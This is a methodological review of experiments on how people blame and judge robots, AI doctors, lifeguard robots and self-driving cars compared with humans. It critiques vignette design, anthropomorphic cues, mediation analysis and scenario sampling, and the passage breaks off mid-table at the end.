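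Describing a robot as equal to a human evidently doesn't persuade readers that it is. If participants had believed the description of Keido, they should have thought it as responsible as Cyril. To check whether readers believed it, the researchers asked 32 students to rate the three descriptions. The students rated the human's responsibility for its actions at 5.9 out of 7, the humanoid robot's at 3.6 and the automated system's at 3.3. They also thought the robot was less able than the human to tell right from wrong.

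These ratings can't explain why the automated system attracted more blame than the robot, since the students thought both about equally responsible. Hristova and Grinberg suggest that because the system had so little moral agency, participants shifted responsibility to its designers. But that should lower the system's own blame rating, unless participants used that rating to blame the designers. The experiment had no question about designers that could settle this. The descriptions also differ in several ways, including the agents' names and human-like qualities. Only the artificial agents are in 2050, when readers might expect better safety equipment. Setting Cyril's version in 2050 too would remove that difference.

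### The competence confound

Even when a vignette describes a repairman and a repair robot in identical words, readers make different assumptions about them. They can assume that the repairman is qualified, free to refuse, and accountable for what he does, but they don't know whether any of this is true of the robot. The comparison then mixes the effect of being a machine with the effect of being an agent of unknown competence. The euthanasia studies may have the same problem.

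Malle and Scheutz argued that because the wording was identical, readers probably saw the two agents as having similar capacities. As some evidence for this, most participants gave the same kinds of reasons for judging both. But in the third experiment, participants rated the human higher on a scale that combined how far they would trust the agent, how comfortable they would feel relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it was and how well its co-workers liked it. On this scale from 1 to 7, the human averaged 4.9 and the artificial agents between 4.1 and 4.3. The scale measures general favour as well as competence, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to doubts about ability.

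Such doubts matter more in the mine train story because readers learn only that the repairman or robot "determines" that the train will hit the wall. Anyone who doubts the robot's judgment can therefore doubt that the crash will happen.

Suppose a reader would sacrifice one miner only to prevent at least three deaths on average. She trusts the repairman completely, so she expects four deaths if he does nothing, and she approves of switching the train. When the agent is a robot, she thinks there is a 30% chance that it has misread the situation and the train would have stopped safely. She therefore expects only 2.8 deaths if it does nothing (70% of four), and she disapproves of switching the train. The results would show an agent effect even though she applied the same moral rule to both agents.

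Assumptions about a robot's abilities can also increase blame. A reader who thinks robots calculate perfectly may blame a robot more for letting four people die, assuming it can't have been confused. Assumptions about freedom may reduce blame, if the reader thinks the robot could only carry out its program. If the vignette doesn't specify the robot's abilities and freedom, the researcher can't predict the direction of the bias or subtract it afterwards.

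### One story in three wordings

There are several ways to deal with the problem, and each makes something different equal. The simplest changes only the noun and pronoun:

> The [repairman / repair robot] determines that a runaway train will kill four miners. If [he / it] switches the train to a side rail, the train will kill one.

Only the noun differs, so any difference in judgment must come from the noun and what it brings to mind. This wording is suitable for learning how people would react to a brief news report about a robot. It can't show whether they would react differently to a robot they thought was as capable and free as the man.

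A second wording states the facts that readers would otherwise guess:

> A runaway train will kill four miners unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one. The [repairman / repair robot] on duty has handled emergencies here for five years and has never misjudged one. Company rules leave the decision to [him / it].

The narrator now confirms the danger, and both agents have the same record and authority. Langer and colleagues suggest that labels might matter less when researchers state how well a system performs. But participants may still interpret the same record differently, since five years without a mistake may seem impressive for a man and merely normal for a machine. One sentence about ability may also be too weak, since Bigman and Gray found that a machine's superior expertise reduced aversion only when they made it especially obvious.

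According to a summary of the work by Dafoe and colleagues, adding background details evens out beliefs about those details and closely related matters, but not about less related ones. Readers of the second wording may agree about the robot's record and still disagree about who made it or who will answer for it. A third wording tries to equalise these beliefs too, using different sentences for each agent:

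The human version reads, "The repairman on duty learned the job from experienced colleagues and passed the company's safety test. His instructors never told him what to do in this situation. The company will review his decision and can dismiss him." The robot version reads, "The repair robot on duty learned the job from records of past repairs and passed the company's safety test. Its engineers never programmed a response to this situation. The company will review its decision and can take it out of service."

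This comes closest to comparing a man and a machine in the same position, but it adds new differences. Engineers appear in only one version, and Chen and Xie's results suggest that mentioning them can lower approval. Losing a job is also worse for a person than going out of service is for a robot. If judgments of the man and the machine differ, a critic can attribute the gap to any of these details.

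The choice between equal wording and equal meaning depends on the study's purpose. With equal wording, an experiment measures the total effect of learning that the agent is a machine, including any doubts about its competence. Equal meaning comes closer to isolating the effect without those doubts, but a robot that resembles a human in every respect is no longer the kind of machine the researcher set out to study.

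The most informative design keeps the outcome sentence the same and randomly varies both the agent and whether readers see the sentences about its record and authority. If robots get 12 points less approval than humans without those sentences and 4 points less with them, readers' assumptions about ability or authority probably explain much of the difference. To separate the effects of ability and authority, the researcher would have to vary the sentences about record and authority independently. With a large enough sample, the researcher can also randomly vary whether the description mentions engineers or uses a different label for the agent.

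Dafoe and colleagues also consider describing a chance event within the story. The mine could have both a repairman and a robot, with a random rota deciding which was on duty that night. This would stop readers from inferring that a mine with a robot is richer, newer or more dangerous. It wouldn't equalise their beliefs about the repairman and the robot themselves, because the rota randomises only which of them is on duty.

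### Finding out what readers pictured

Researchers need to ask participants how they interpreted the story, however carefully it is worded. Four questions cover the main assumptions, and both groups should get matching versions.

| What to check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Describe the repairman or robot you had in mind. | A sentence or two |
| Ability | How likely was it to judge the danger correctly? | 0 to 100% |
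| Autonomy | Could it have chosen differently? | Scale from "not at all" to "completely" |
| Decision maker | Who decided what would happen to the train? | The agent, its trainers or programmers, the company, someone else; more than one allowed |

The written descriptions can reveal problems that rating scales miss, such as participants imagining a machine that a person controls remotely. The last question is especially useful when the story doesn't mention the robot's makers. If a third of participants say that the programmers decided, the average rating for "the robot" is partly a judgment of the programmers.

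Asking these questions before the moral judgment draws attention to the robot's competence and may change the judgment. If they come afterwards, the answers may be affected by what the agent did. In their first experiment, Malle and Scheutz found that participants rated agents that had switched the train more favourably than agents that had left it alone. The safest approach is to put the questions to a separate group who read the story only up to the decision, and to revise the wording until that group's answers show that the two agents match on whatever the researcher wants to hold constant. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a remaining difference is acceptable. The same questions can also come at the end of the main experiment as a second check.

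Excluding participants who didn't accept the story's premise can change the result. In the same experiment, among participants who saw a single picture, average blame was 27.8 for the mechanical robot and 38.7 for the human. The difference disappeared when Malle and Scheutz excluded the 56 people who had rejected the robot as a target of blame, many of whom had expressed this by setting the slider to zero.

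Both results are worth reporting, but the second no longer compares randomly assigned groups. Only participants who read about a robot could be excluded for refusing to blame one, so those who remained in that group were the most willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, while the group who read about a human still included everyone. Statistically adjusting for perceived ability has a similar weakness, because people's ratings of ability may depend on their moral judgment. If the answers suggest that assumptions about ability explain the agent effect, the better test is a new experiment that randomly varies the stated ability.

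## Giving the agent human-like features

Readers also draw conclusions about a robot from its face, its name or a detail such as a hobby. Researchers usually expect human-like features to change moral judgments by increasing mind perception, meaning how much people think an entity can plan and act (agency) and feel (experience).

Researchers describe the second step in two ways. Some expect people to blame a machine more when they see more mind in it, while others expect people to judge it more as they would judge a human. These predictions conflict if, for example, people already blame a robot more than a human for letting four miners die. A human-like face should then increase the robot's blame under the first prediction and reduce it under the second. A researcher therefore needs to say beforehand which prediction the experiment tests.

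### Drawings of the repair robot

Malle and Scheutz tested appearance by adding drawings to the mine train story. All participants in the robot versions read the same description, but some saw a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one. In the first experiment, which had 633 participants across all versions, people who read the neutral wording gave the human 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They gave the mechanical robot 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for leaving it alone. The humanoid robot, like the human, got more blame for switching the train than for leaving it alone.

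The second experiment, with 941 people, failed to replicate this result, and participants blamed every agent more for acting. The third, with 423 people, changed the act to dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train. The table shows how much more blame each agent got for acting than for not acting. A negative number means more blame for not acting.

| Experiment and robot | Human | Robot | Gap |
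|---|---|---|---|
| First, mechanical drawing | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| First, humanoid drawing | 20.1 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Second, mechanical drawing | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Third, mechanical drawing | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |
| Third, no drawing | 30.7 | 0.0 | 30.7 |

Malle and Scheutz conclude that people judge a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but don't judge a humanoid robot differently from a human. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human (p = 0.014) and the humanoid robot did not, but the direct comparison between the two robots gave p = 0.11. In the third experiment, the mechanical drawing gave p = 0.08. The version without a drawing was reported as p = 0.031, but that is from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value is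 about 0.06. All the differences point the same way, so the effect may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

Participants who saw no drawing of the robot blamed it equally for acting and not acting, which is closer to the pattern for the mechanical robot than to the pattern for the human. Malle and Scheutz infer that these participants pictured something mechanical. They didn't ask participants to describe the robot they imagined, though, and readers today may picture something else.

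Their data do not support the idea that the drawings worked through mind perception. Participants in the third experiment rated whether robots can feel fear, pain and pleasure, and whether they have self-control, deliberate thought and memory. The ratings were the same whichever version people had seen. But the questions were about robots in general, so someone could have seen more mind in the humanoid robot without changing their opinion of robots as a class.

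### Robots that look almost human

People often find a robot creepy when it looks almost human. Roboticists call this the uncanny valley, because liking rises as robots become more human-like, drops sharply just before they look fully human, and then recovers. Two experiments published in 2021, one with 150 visitors to a Finnish library and one with 398 people online, tested whether the drop extends to moral judgments.

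Each participant read a set of sacrificial dilemmas beside a picture of one of four agents: a man, Honda's plainly robotic Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of Sonny and a human face. Participants rated the same decisions as less moral when the agent was Sonny or the blend. In the online experiment, the difference averaged about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The three robots had scored similarly on agency when people rated the pictures, so differences in perceived agency are unlikely to explain the result.

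*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* followed this up in 2023 with 624 participants and full-body photographs of a man and four real robots. This time the result depended on the decision. When the agent killed one person to save others, participants rated the decision 0.36 points less moral (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.72) if one of the two creepiest robots had made it than if the man had. When the agent refused, they rated the creepy robots' decision about 0.35 points more moral on average than the same decision by the man and the least creepy-looking robot.

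The creepiest robot in this experiment was a very human-like android, but the second creepiest looked very mechanical and seemed to account for most of the effect. The result is therefore better evidence of a penalty for creepy robots than of a penalty for human-like robots.

Another experiment, with 221 library visitors, used computer-generated faces and found no penalty. The paper suggests that only photorealistic pictures produce a penalty. That may be right, but the confidence interval just included a penalty as large as the one in the 2021 online experiment.

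The two lines of research conflict. In Malle and Scheutz's experiments, a human-like appearance seemed to bring judgments of a robot closer to judgments of a human. In the 2021 experiments, it made the robot's decisions seem worse than a human's. Both could be true, because the 2021 penalty applied whether or not the robot acted, so people could still object more to an android's acting than to its holding back, as they do with a human. The 2023 results are harder to reconcile with the mine experiments. The difference between judgments of acting and not acting was smaller for both drawn robots in the mine experiments than for the human, but larger for the creepy robots in the 2023 photographs.

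*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* attributes the conflict mainly to the dilemmas. Its agents were personally involved in the killing, while the repair robot only switched a train. The studies also differ in whether they asked about blame or the morality of the decision, and in whether they used drawings or photographs. The drawings could matter because Malle and Scheutz's participants rated the two robots equally trustworthy and likeable, which suggests they didn't find the humanoid one creepy. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing drawings or photographs of the same robots with both kinds of dilemma, and asking about both blame and the morality of the decision each time.

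### Names, hobbies and life stories

A vignette can also make an agent seem human without a picture. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories based on real incidents, such as a hospital algorithm that gave vaccine priority to the wrong people. In an experiment with 163 participants, some read about a nameless AI program, while others read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old male who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog, and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*.

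The biography raised mind ratings from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale, so participants still saw little mind in Tay. It also raised ratings of the AI's fault by about 0.66 points (p = 0.02). Blame for the programmers, the company and the government did not fall and, if anything, tended to rise.

A later experiment with 101 people seemed to show blame moving from the company to the AI. In its story, an AI called Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", showed violent videos to a small child. Participants who read about Tony gave the AI a larger share of responsibility (*d* = 0.35) and the company a smaller one (*d* = 0.34) than those who read about an unnamed AI. But participants had to divide 100% among five parties, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for at least one other party. The tests were also one-sided, and with two-sided tests both p-values would be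 about 0.09.

The biographies changed more than how human the AI seemed. Readers learned that "Tay determined the order" in which staff got the vaccine, whereas the nameless program "was used to determine" it, which implies that somebody else was in charge. Readers also learned that Tony could make intentional decisions. Since blame depends partly on intention, being told this could have led them to blame Tony more, even without the detail about the guitar.

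*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* found that describing an AI in human rather than mechanical terms made no significant difference to how participants judged it. Participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform, either a human or an AI described in one of these two ways, whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. They blamed the human less than the AI advisers. Joo's AIs had shown children violence or treated people unfairly, while this adviser made a mistake. Human-like details may matter more when readers suspect bad intentions, but nobody has varied both the details and the apparent intentions in one experiment.

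### The ability to plan and the ability to feel

If mind perception does affect moral judgment, we still need to know which part of it matters. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* also reports an experiment on whether people judge a machine more like a human when they perceive more mind in it. The researchers introduced 625 people in the UK to Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants rated Alice's mind and then judged nine of her actions, such as plagiarising song lyrics or accidentally digging up a grave.

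For each action, they rated how wrong, harmful and intentional it was. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted equations that predict wrongness from harm (*H*) and intention (*I*). For the human Alice, the equation was

wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*

The last term allows harm to matter more when the act is more intentional. The equations for the machines have the same form, and they give these predictions for acts that cause the greatest possible harm:

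| Act | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely accidental | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Completely intentional | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The equations predict almost the same judgments for the high-agency machine as for a human. For the low-agency machine, they predict a smaller difference in wrongness between accidental and deliberate harm. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, predicted wrongness differed from the human's by 0.068 for the low-agency machine and by 0.030 for the high-agency machine. Higher agency therefore more than halved the gap, although the gap was already small.

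The researchers conclude that judgments become more human-like with perceived agency but not with perceived experience. The evidence about experience is much less clear. They fitted the equations twice, once adjusting for stable differences between participants, and dropped every term involving experience because none was significant both times. This doesn't show that experience had no effect. They also gave no confidence intervals for the two average gaps.

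In Joo's first study, which measured mind perception without trying to change it, experience seemed to matter more than agency. Each extra point of perceived experience went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with 1 percentage point for agency. Part of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires, because Joo counted being aware of one's surroundings as agency, while the Alice study counted being aware of things as experience. The agency score in the Alice study also included telling right from wrong, so a machine may score high on agency simply because people think it can do that.

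Stories about an agent's feelings can also change how much moral knowledge people think it has. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors Varies By Perceived Ability* (Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025), 720 people read a backstory about a robot or a human, then watched a video of that agent pushing someone over. The backstory described the agent's physical feelings, social emotions or thinking, or was a default version. Participants thought robots with emotional backstories had more moral knowledge than other robots, but overall they still judged the human more moral. They saw about as much intent in the robot's push as in the human's.

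This supports the first step of the chain but only part of the second, because participants judged the agent's moral capacities, not how much blame it deserved. In the human versions, participants thought a person with a backstory about thinking had less emotional and moral knowledge than other people. Readers normally assume that a person has feelings, so an experimenter who dwells on a person's intellect may unintentionally suggest that the person lacks them.

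### Why human-likeness isn't one variable

*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) separates human-like cues, such as names, voices and avatars, from the human qualities people attribute to a machine as a result. Psychologists call the attribution "anthropomorphism", but a researcher can randomise only the cue. Each kind of cue can also affect judgments in ways that don't depend on this attribution.

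| Cue | Example | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Photograph of an android | Creepiness |
| Language | "Tay determined the order" | Who seems to be in charge |
| Biography | A dog and a favourite film | How seriously readers take the story |
| Stated abilities | "Can make intentional decisions" | Intent, competence, moral knowledge |
| Stated feelings | Enjoys a cool breeze | Perceived autonomy |

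A picture of a robot can affect moral judgments in two opposing ways. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, the creepiest robot was also the one whose mind ratings came closest to the man's. If creepiness lowers approval while perceived mind makes people judge the robot more like a human, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that appearance doesn't matter. Creepiness also doesn't always count against a robot. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants saw people abusing robots, and they were angriest about the abuse of the robot they found eeriest.

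Describing one human-like feature in words can also lead readers to infer another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on an AI assistant called Corion. In one, some participants read that Corion could feel pleasure and had moods, while others read that it couldn't feel anything. The first description raised ratings of Corion's ability to feel by 63 points out of 100. It also raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by 37 points, although it didn't mention autonomy. In another experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its ability to feel by about 30 points. So if a robot described as having feelings gets more blame, a researcher can't assume that the feelings are the reason, because readers may have concluded that the robot was freer to choose.

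### Testing whether mind perception is the cause

Researchers often test the whole chain with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. The simplest version multiplies the cue's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. Tony's description raised mind ratings by 0.84 points. In Joo's first study, each extra point of mind perception went with 3.81 percentage points more responsibility for the AI. If both figures described causes and effects in the same story, the description would add about 3.2 percentage points of responsibility through mind perception.

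Random assignment supports only the first figure. Joo randomly assigned who read about Tony, but not who saw a mind in him. Science-fiction fans, for example, might see more mind in machines and also be more willing to hold them responsible, even if neither attitude causes the other. If such differences between readers explained half of the 3.81, the true effect would be 1.6 points instead of 3.2.

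*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) sets out the assumption that mediation analysis needs. Here, it means that differences in mind perception must be as good as random among people who read the same description and have the same measured background. Even a randomised experiment can't test this directly, so the paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result would change if the assumption were wrong by various amounts. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out that many researchers who accept such an assumption for a randomised treatment find it much less plausible for a mediator.

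Asking about mind after the moral question adds another problem, because the moral judgment may change the mind rating. Someone who has just blamed a robot may justify the blame by deciding that the robot knew what it was doing. Events in a story do affect mind ratings. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed minds to digital avatars that someone had harmed, and saw more mind in a robot after imagining people treating it kindly. A mediation analysis can look equally convincing whether mind perception changed blame or blame changed mind perception.

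The Alice study and *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* asked the questions about mind first. This order rules out this reverse influence, but the mind questions may then affect the moral judgment, just as early questions about competence may. A researcher can check for this by leaving out the mind questions for a random group of participants. Neither step addresses the problem of the science-fiction fans.

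The same limits apply to statistical control. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that the penalty for creepy robots that killed one to save others was no longer significant after adjusting for how creepy each participant found the robot. But the estimate fell only from 1.08 to 0.74, so about two-thirds of it remained. Adjusting for mind perception left it at 0.99. For robots that refused, adjusting for creepiness made the reversed effect slightly larger. These figures count against mind perception as the main explanation, but they don't establish that creepiness is the main explanation either. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) explains that even if an effect vanishes after such an adjustment, this doesn't prove that all of it passed through the mediator.

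A better approach is to vary the supposed cause. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) describes "mechanism experiments", in which researchers randomise the mediator itself. Researchers can't assign a perception directly, but they can randomly assign information that should shift it. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this an encouragement design. It works only if the information affects blame solely through the perception in question, and the statement that Tony could make intentional decisions probably affects blame in other ways too.

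*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a parallel design, which combines an experiment that measures the mediator with one that randomises it. For the repair robot, the first experiment would show participants either the mechanical or the humanoid drawing and measure both blame and how well they think the robot can plan. The second would pair each drawing with a statement that the robot compares the likely results of its options before acting, or with a statement that it carries out a fixed series of steps.

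If the humanoid drawing changes blame because readers assume that a human-like robot can plan, the drawing should matter less once the text says whether the robot can plan. If it matters just as much, readers are probably responding to something else about it, such as creepiness. A separate group should rate every version for planning, feeling, competence, autonomy and creepiness, to check that the statements mainly changed the ratings for planning. Using several versions of each statement helps ensure that the result doesn't depend on one sentence. A researcher can find out without further assumptions whether the drawing still matters when the text says how the robot decides. Calculating what share of the drawing's effect passes through perceived planning requires further assumptions, even with both experiments.

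## Choosing the scenarios

People may judge the same robot differently when it repairs a mine railway, practises medicine or drives a car. Many research teams nevertheless test only one story or close variants of it. Changing one event in a story can create, remove or reverse an agent effect.

### One patient, two decisions

The basic story in the euthanasia experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues is set in 2051. A man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never wake. The doctor then either switches off his life support or keeps it on. In the first study, participants approved of switching it off less when the doctor was a robot, by an average of 0.76 points on a seven-point scale (*d* of roughly 0.6). They approved of keeping it on about equally for both doctors. A Czech version produced the same pattern, with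 a gap of 0.52 points for switching off.

Later versions divided the decision between an adviser and a doctor with the final say. Among 1,154 English speakers, replacing both humans with machines lowered approval of switching life support off by 0.63 points and again made no difference to approval of keeping it on. Giving a human the final say didn't fully restore approval. In a Finnish and an English study, all-human pairs scored 0.57 and 0.77 points above the average for pairs that included an AI adviser. So if a story mentions in passing that software made the prognosis, ratings of its "human" version may already include part of the penalty for machines.

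Laakasuo and colleagues had 830 people read about an elderly, terminally ill patient who can't breathe properly and repeatedly asks for help. The doctor withholds a respirator, removes one, gives pain relief that proves fatal, or sedates the patient so deeply that he dies. Participants still approved of the human doctor more overall, by 0.43 points, and the gap was significant for every treatment except removing a respirator, which is the closest match to the coma story. These results are less clear than the summary in the abstract, where Laakasuo and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when a conscious patient asked to die.

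| What the doctor does | Extra approval for the human (points out of 7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a comatose patient's life support | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
| Keeps it on | No significant gap | – |
| Removes a respirator from a patient who asks to die | 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.70 |
| Switches off life support, after praise for the doctor's competence | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
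| Keeps it on, after the same praise | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.71 |

The interval for the patient who asks to die includes zero, but it also includes a gap almost as large as the one in the coma story. The two patients also differ in age, illness and suffering, so even a clear difference between the studies wouldn't show that the request to die caused it.

The last two rows come from an experiment on competence with 1,089 participants. Some read that colleagues praised the doctor's abilities, while others read that the doctor kept making mistakes. When the human and the robot were both described as competent, the gap for switching off life support was no longer significant, and Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that perceived incompetence partly explains it. But a gap then appeared for keeping life support on, where earlier experiments had found none. Averaged over both decisions, the gap was not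 significantly smaller for competent doctors than for incompetent ones (p = 0.31). Doubts about competence may therefore help explain which decision lowers approval of the robot, but they don't explain why people approve of the robot less overall.

The evidence on explainability is weaker still. In the last experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI doctor that used either a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, or one it couldn't, such as a deep neural network. Approval was 0.21 points higher for explainable methods, a difference that accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Raising the AI's accuracy by about 12 percentage points made up for a missing explanation. No participant read about a human doctor, and people might object just as much to one who couldn't explain a decision, so the experiment can't show whether a lack of explanation contributes to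 the gap.

### Whom the lifeguard saves

In a sacrificial dilemma, the agent must act to save the greater number. If participants blame a robot for not diverting a train, they may want it to save more people, or they may just dislike its inaction. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this ambiguity with a story in which the agent acts either way. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two motorboaters or the fisherman.

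The eight experiments had 3,752 participants in total. In the first, participants approved of the robot's decision 1.01 points more when it rescued the innocent fisherman than when it rescued the two motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant.

Later experiments varied who was drunk. When the fisherman had caused the accident and the lifeguard rescued him, English-speaking participants found the robot's decision 0.69 points less acceptable than the human's. When the motorboaters had caused it and the lifeguard rescued them, participants judged the robot and the human alike, although a Czech version found a gap of 0.40 points here too. In another experiment, either everyone was drunk or nobody was. Participants now preferred the rescue of two people to the rescue of one, and they rated the robot 0.49 points lower than the human for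 rescuing only one.

Changing who was at fault therefore reversed which rescue people preferred, but not the agent effect. When Sundvall and colleagues pooled their experiments, participants rated the robot 0.29 standard deviations below the human for rescuing the party at fault. For rescuing the innocent party, the difference was 0.06 and not significant.

A survey on the website of Finland's public broadcaster shows how much one detail can matter. About 19,000 visitors rated a robot's rescue of the fisherman and its rescue of the motorboaters on a seven-point scale. When the motorboaters were drunk, the average ratings were 6.32 for rescuing the fisherman and 2.94 for rescuing the motorboaters. When a mechanical fault had caused the crash, the averages were 4.93 and 5.10. The survey had no human lifeguard, so it doesn't measure the agent effect. But the cause of the accident changed ratings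 far more than the choice of agent did in any of the experiments.

Results from two scenarios contradict Sundvall and colleagues' conclusion that people judge a robot more harshly than a human mainly when it makes the worse of two decisions. Researchers therefore can't rely on that conclusion to predict where an agent effect will appear. In the first study of the coma story, participants approved of switching off life support more than of keeping it on, yet the robot got less approval than a human only for switching it off. In the drone-strike dilemma, most participants wanted a launch, but they blamed the human pilot more than the machine for cancelling it.

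The lifeguard story is also hard to reconcile with the theory, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes. Rescuing the two drunk motorboaters has the better outcome if only the number of lives counts, but people marked the robot down for that decision. The theory still works if people regard saving an innocent person as the better outcome. But to predict judgments with it, a researcher would first have to find out how people value each outcome.

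### Everyday violations

Maninger and Shank used a wider range of stories. They wrote machine versions of 18 violations, three for each of six types: harm, unfairness, betrayal, defying authority, degradation and oppression. Participants rated the machines' violations only slightly less wrong than the humans', but the gap in blame was about ten times as large. On a five-point scale, blame averaged 2.34 for machines and 3.88 for humans. Participants also called 82% of the humans' violations intentional, compared with 44% of the machines', and thought the humans were much more able to change the outcome.

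The small gap in wrongness also varied by type. Wrongness averaged 2.66 for machines and 3.11 for humans when they defied authority, but did not detectably differ for unfairness. A laboratory that tested only a robot turning its back on someone who questions its work might therefore report leniency toward machines, and one that tested only a biased referee might report no agent effect.

Some of this variation may come from the wording, because few stories suit a human and a machine equally well. The robot is questioned by its "user", the human by a boss. The human referee makes bad calls "intentionally", a word missing from the robot's version. In another pair, an image-labelling website identifies a woman's selfie as an overweight bulldog, while in the human version someone tells her that she looks like one. Readers can take the first as a mistake and the second as an insult. A researcher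 can catch such differences by asking a separate group what they think happened in each version and whether it was deliberate.

### Who was driving

Several studies have found that people are harder on self-driving cars than on human drivers. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "blame bias" against driverless cars in both humans and large language models. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich) reports a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges.

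Even within one study, though, the bias can depend on the crash. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared self-driving cars with human drivers in six accident stories, keeping everything but the driver the same within each story. People blamed the self-driving car more in five of the stories, but blamed the human driver much more in the sixth. A follow-up experiment traced the reversal to how far the human driver could have foreseen the incident. If the researchers had tested only the sixth story, they would have reported the opposite bias.

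Two other studies, both cited in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), conflict more directly. In one, participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In the other, people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, describes experiments in which a car with two drivers in shared control kills a pedestrian. When only one driver makes an error, participants blame that driver more, whether it is a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both make errors, participants blame the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*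 that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology and its manufacturers.

Studies of partly automated cars disagree about whether people blame the automation or the human more. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human supervising it. *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, from the news site IO+, describes research at TU Delft in which the driver got most of the blame, even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have prevented.

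These studies ask people to compare different things, which could explain much of the conflict:

| Feature of the story | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A self-driving car in one story, a human driver in another | A human and a machine in the same car |
| Errors | One driver makes an error | Both do |
| Human's role | Driving | Supervising the automation |
| Foreseeability | The human could have seen the danger coming | Nobody could |
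| Others to blame | Only the car and its driver | The manufacturer as well |

The first row matters because people might blame a self-driving car heavily when it is alone on the road, but less when they can blame a careless human in the driver's seat. Even when only one vehicle crashes, the result can depend on what the self-driving car is compared with. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) reviews research in which people blamed an autonomous car more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver.

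To find out which features matter, a researcher could vary them independently while keeping the crash the same. For example, a pedestrian steps into the road, and either a human or a machine is driving. The researcher could randomly vary whether a second driver is present, whether that driver also fails to brake, and whether a parked van hides the pedestrian until the last moment.

### Stories as a sample

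Researchers usually treat participants as a sample because they want to draw conclusions about people who didn't take part. They also want to draw conclusions about stories they didn't test. In 2012, the psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny argued that experimenters should treat their materials as a sample too. Otherwise, they may mistake a peculiarity of a few stories for a general effect.

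Suppose the true agent effect varies from story to story, following a bell curve with mean μ = 0.1 and standard deviation τ = 0.3. The scenario variance, τ², is then 0.09. Effects are measured in standard deviations of individual ratings, and positive numbers mean harsher judgments of machines. The value of τ is an assumption, but it is not unreasonably large, since the two endings of the coma story alone gave effects of about 0.6 and zero.

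A laboratory picks one story and tests it on so many people that it measures that story's effect perfectly. It will get the direction of the average effect wrong if the story's own effect is below zero. Zero lies μ/τ = 0.1/0.3, or one-third of a standard deviation, below the average. The share of a bell curve below that point is

Φ(−μ/τ) = Φ(−0.333) = 0.37

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below any value. About 37% of such studies would therefore point the wrong way, although none of them made a mistake about its own story.

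Two laboratories that each pick a story independently will disagree about the direction if the first effect is positive and the second negative, or the reverse. The probability is

2 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.47

so the two laboratories would contradict each other almost half the time. More participants would only make each laboratory more confident of its own answer.

Using more stories makes a study less likely to get the direction of the effect wrong. If a study averages the effects from *J* independently chosen stories, the standard deviation of that average is τ/√*J*, and the chance that it has the wrong sign is Φ(−μ√*J*/τ).

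| Stories per study | Standard deviation of the average effect | Study points the wrong way | Two studies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 37% | 47% |
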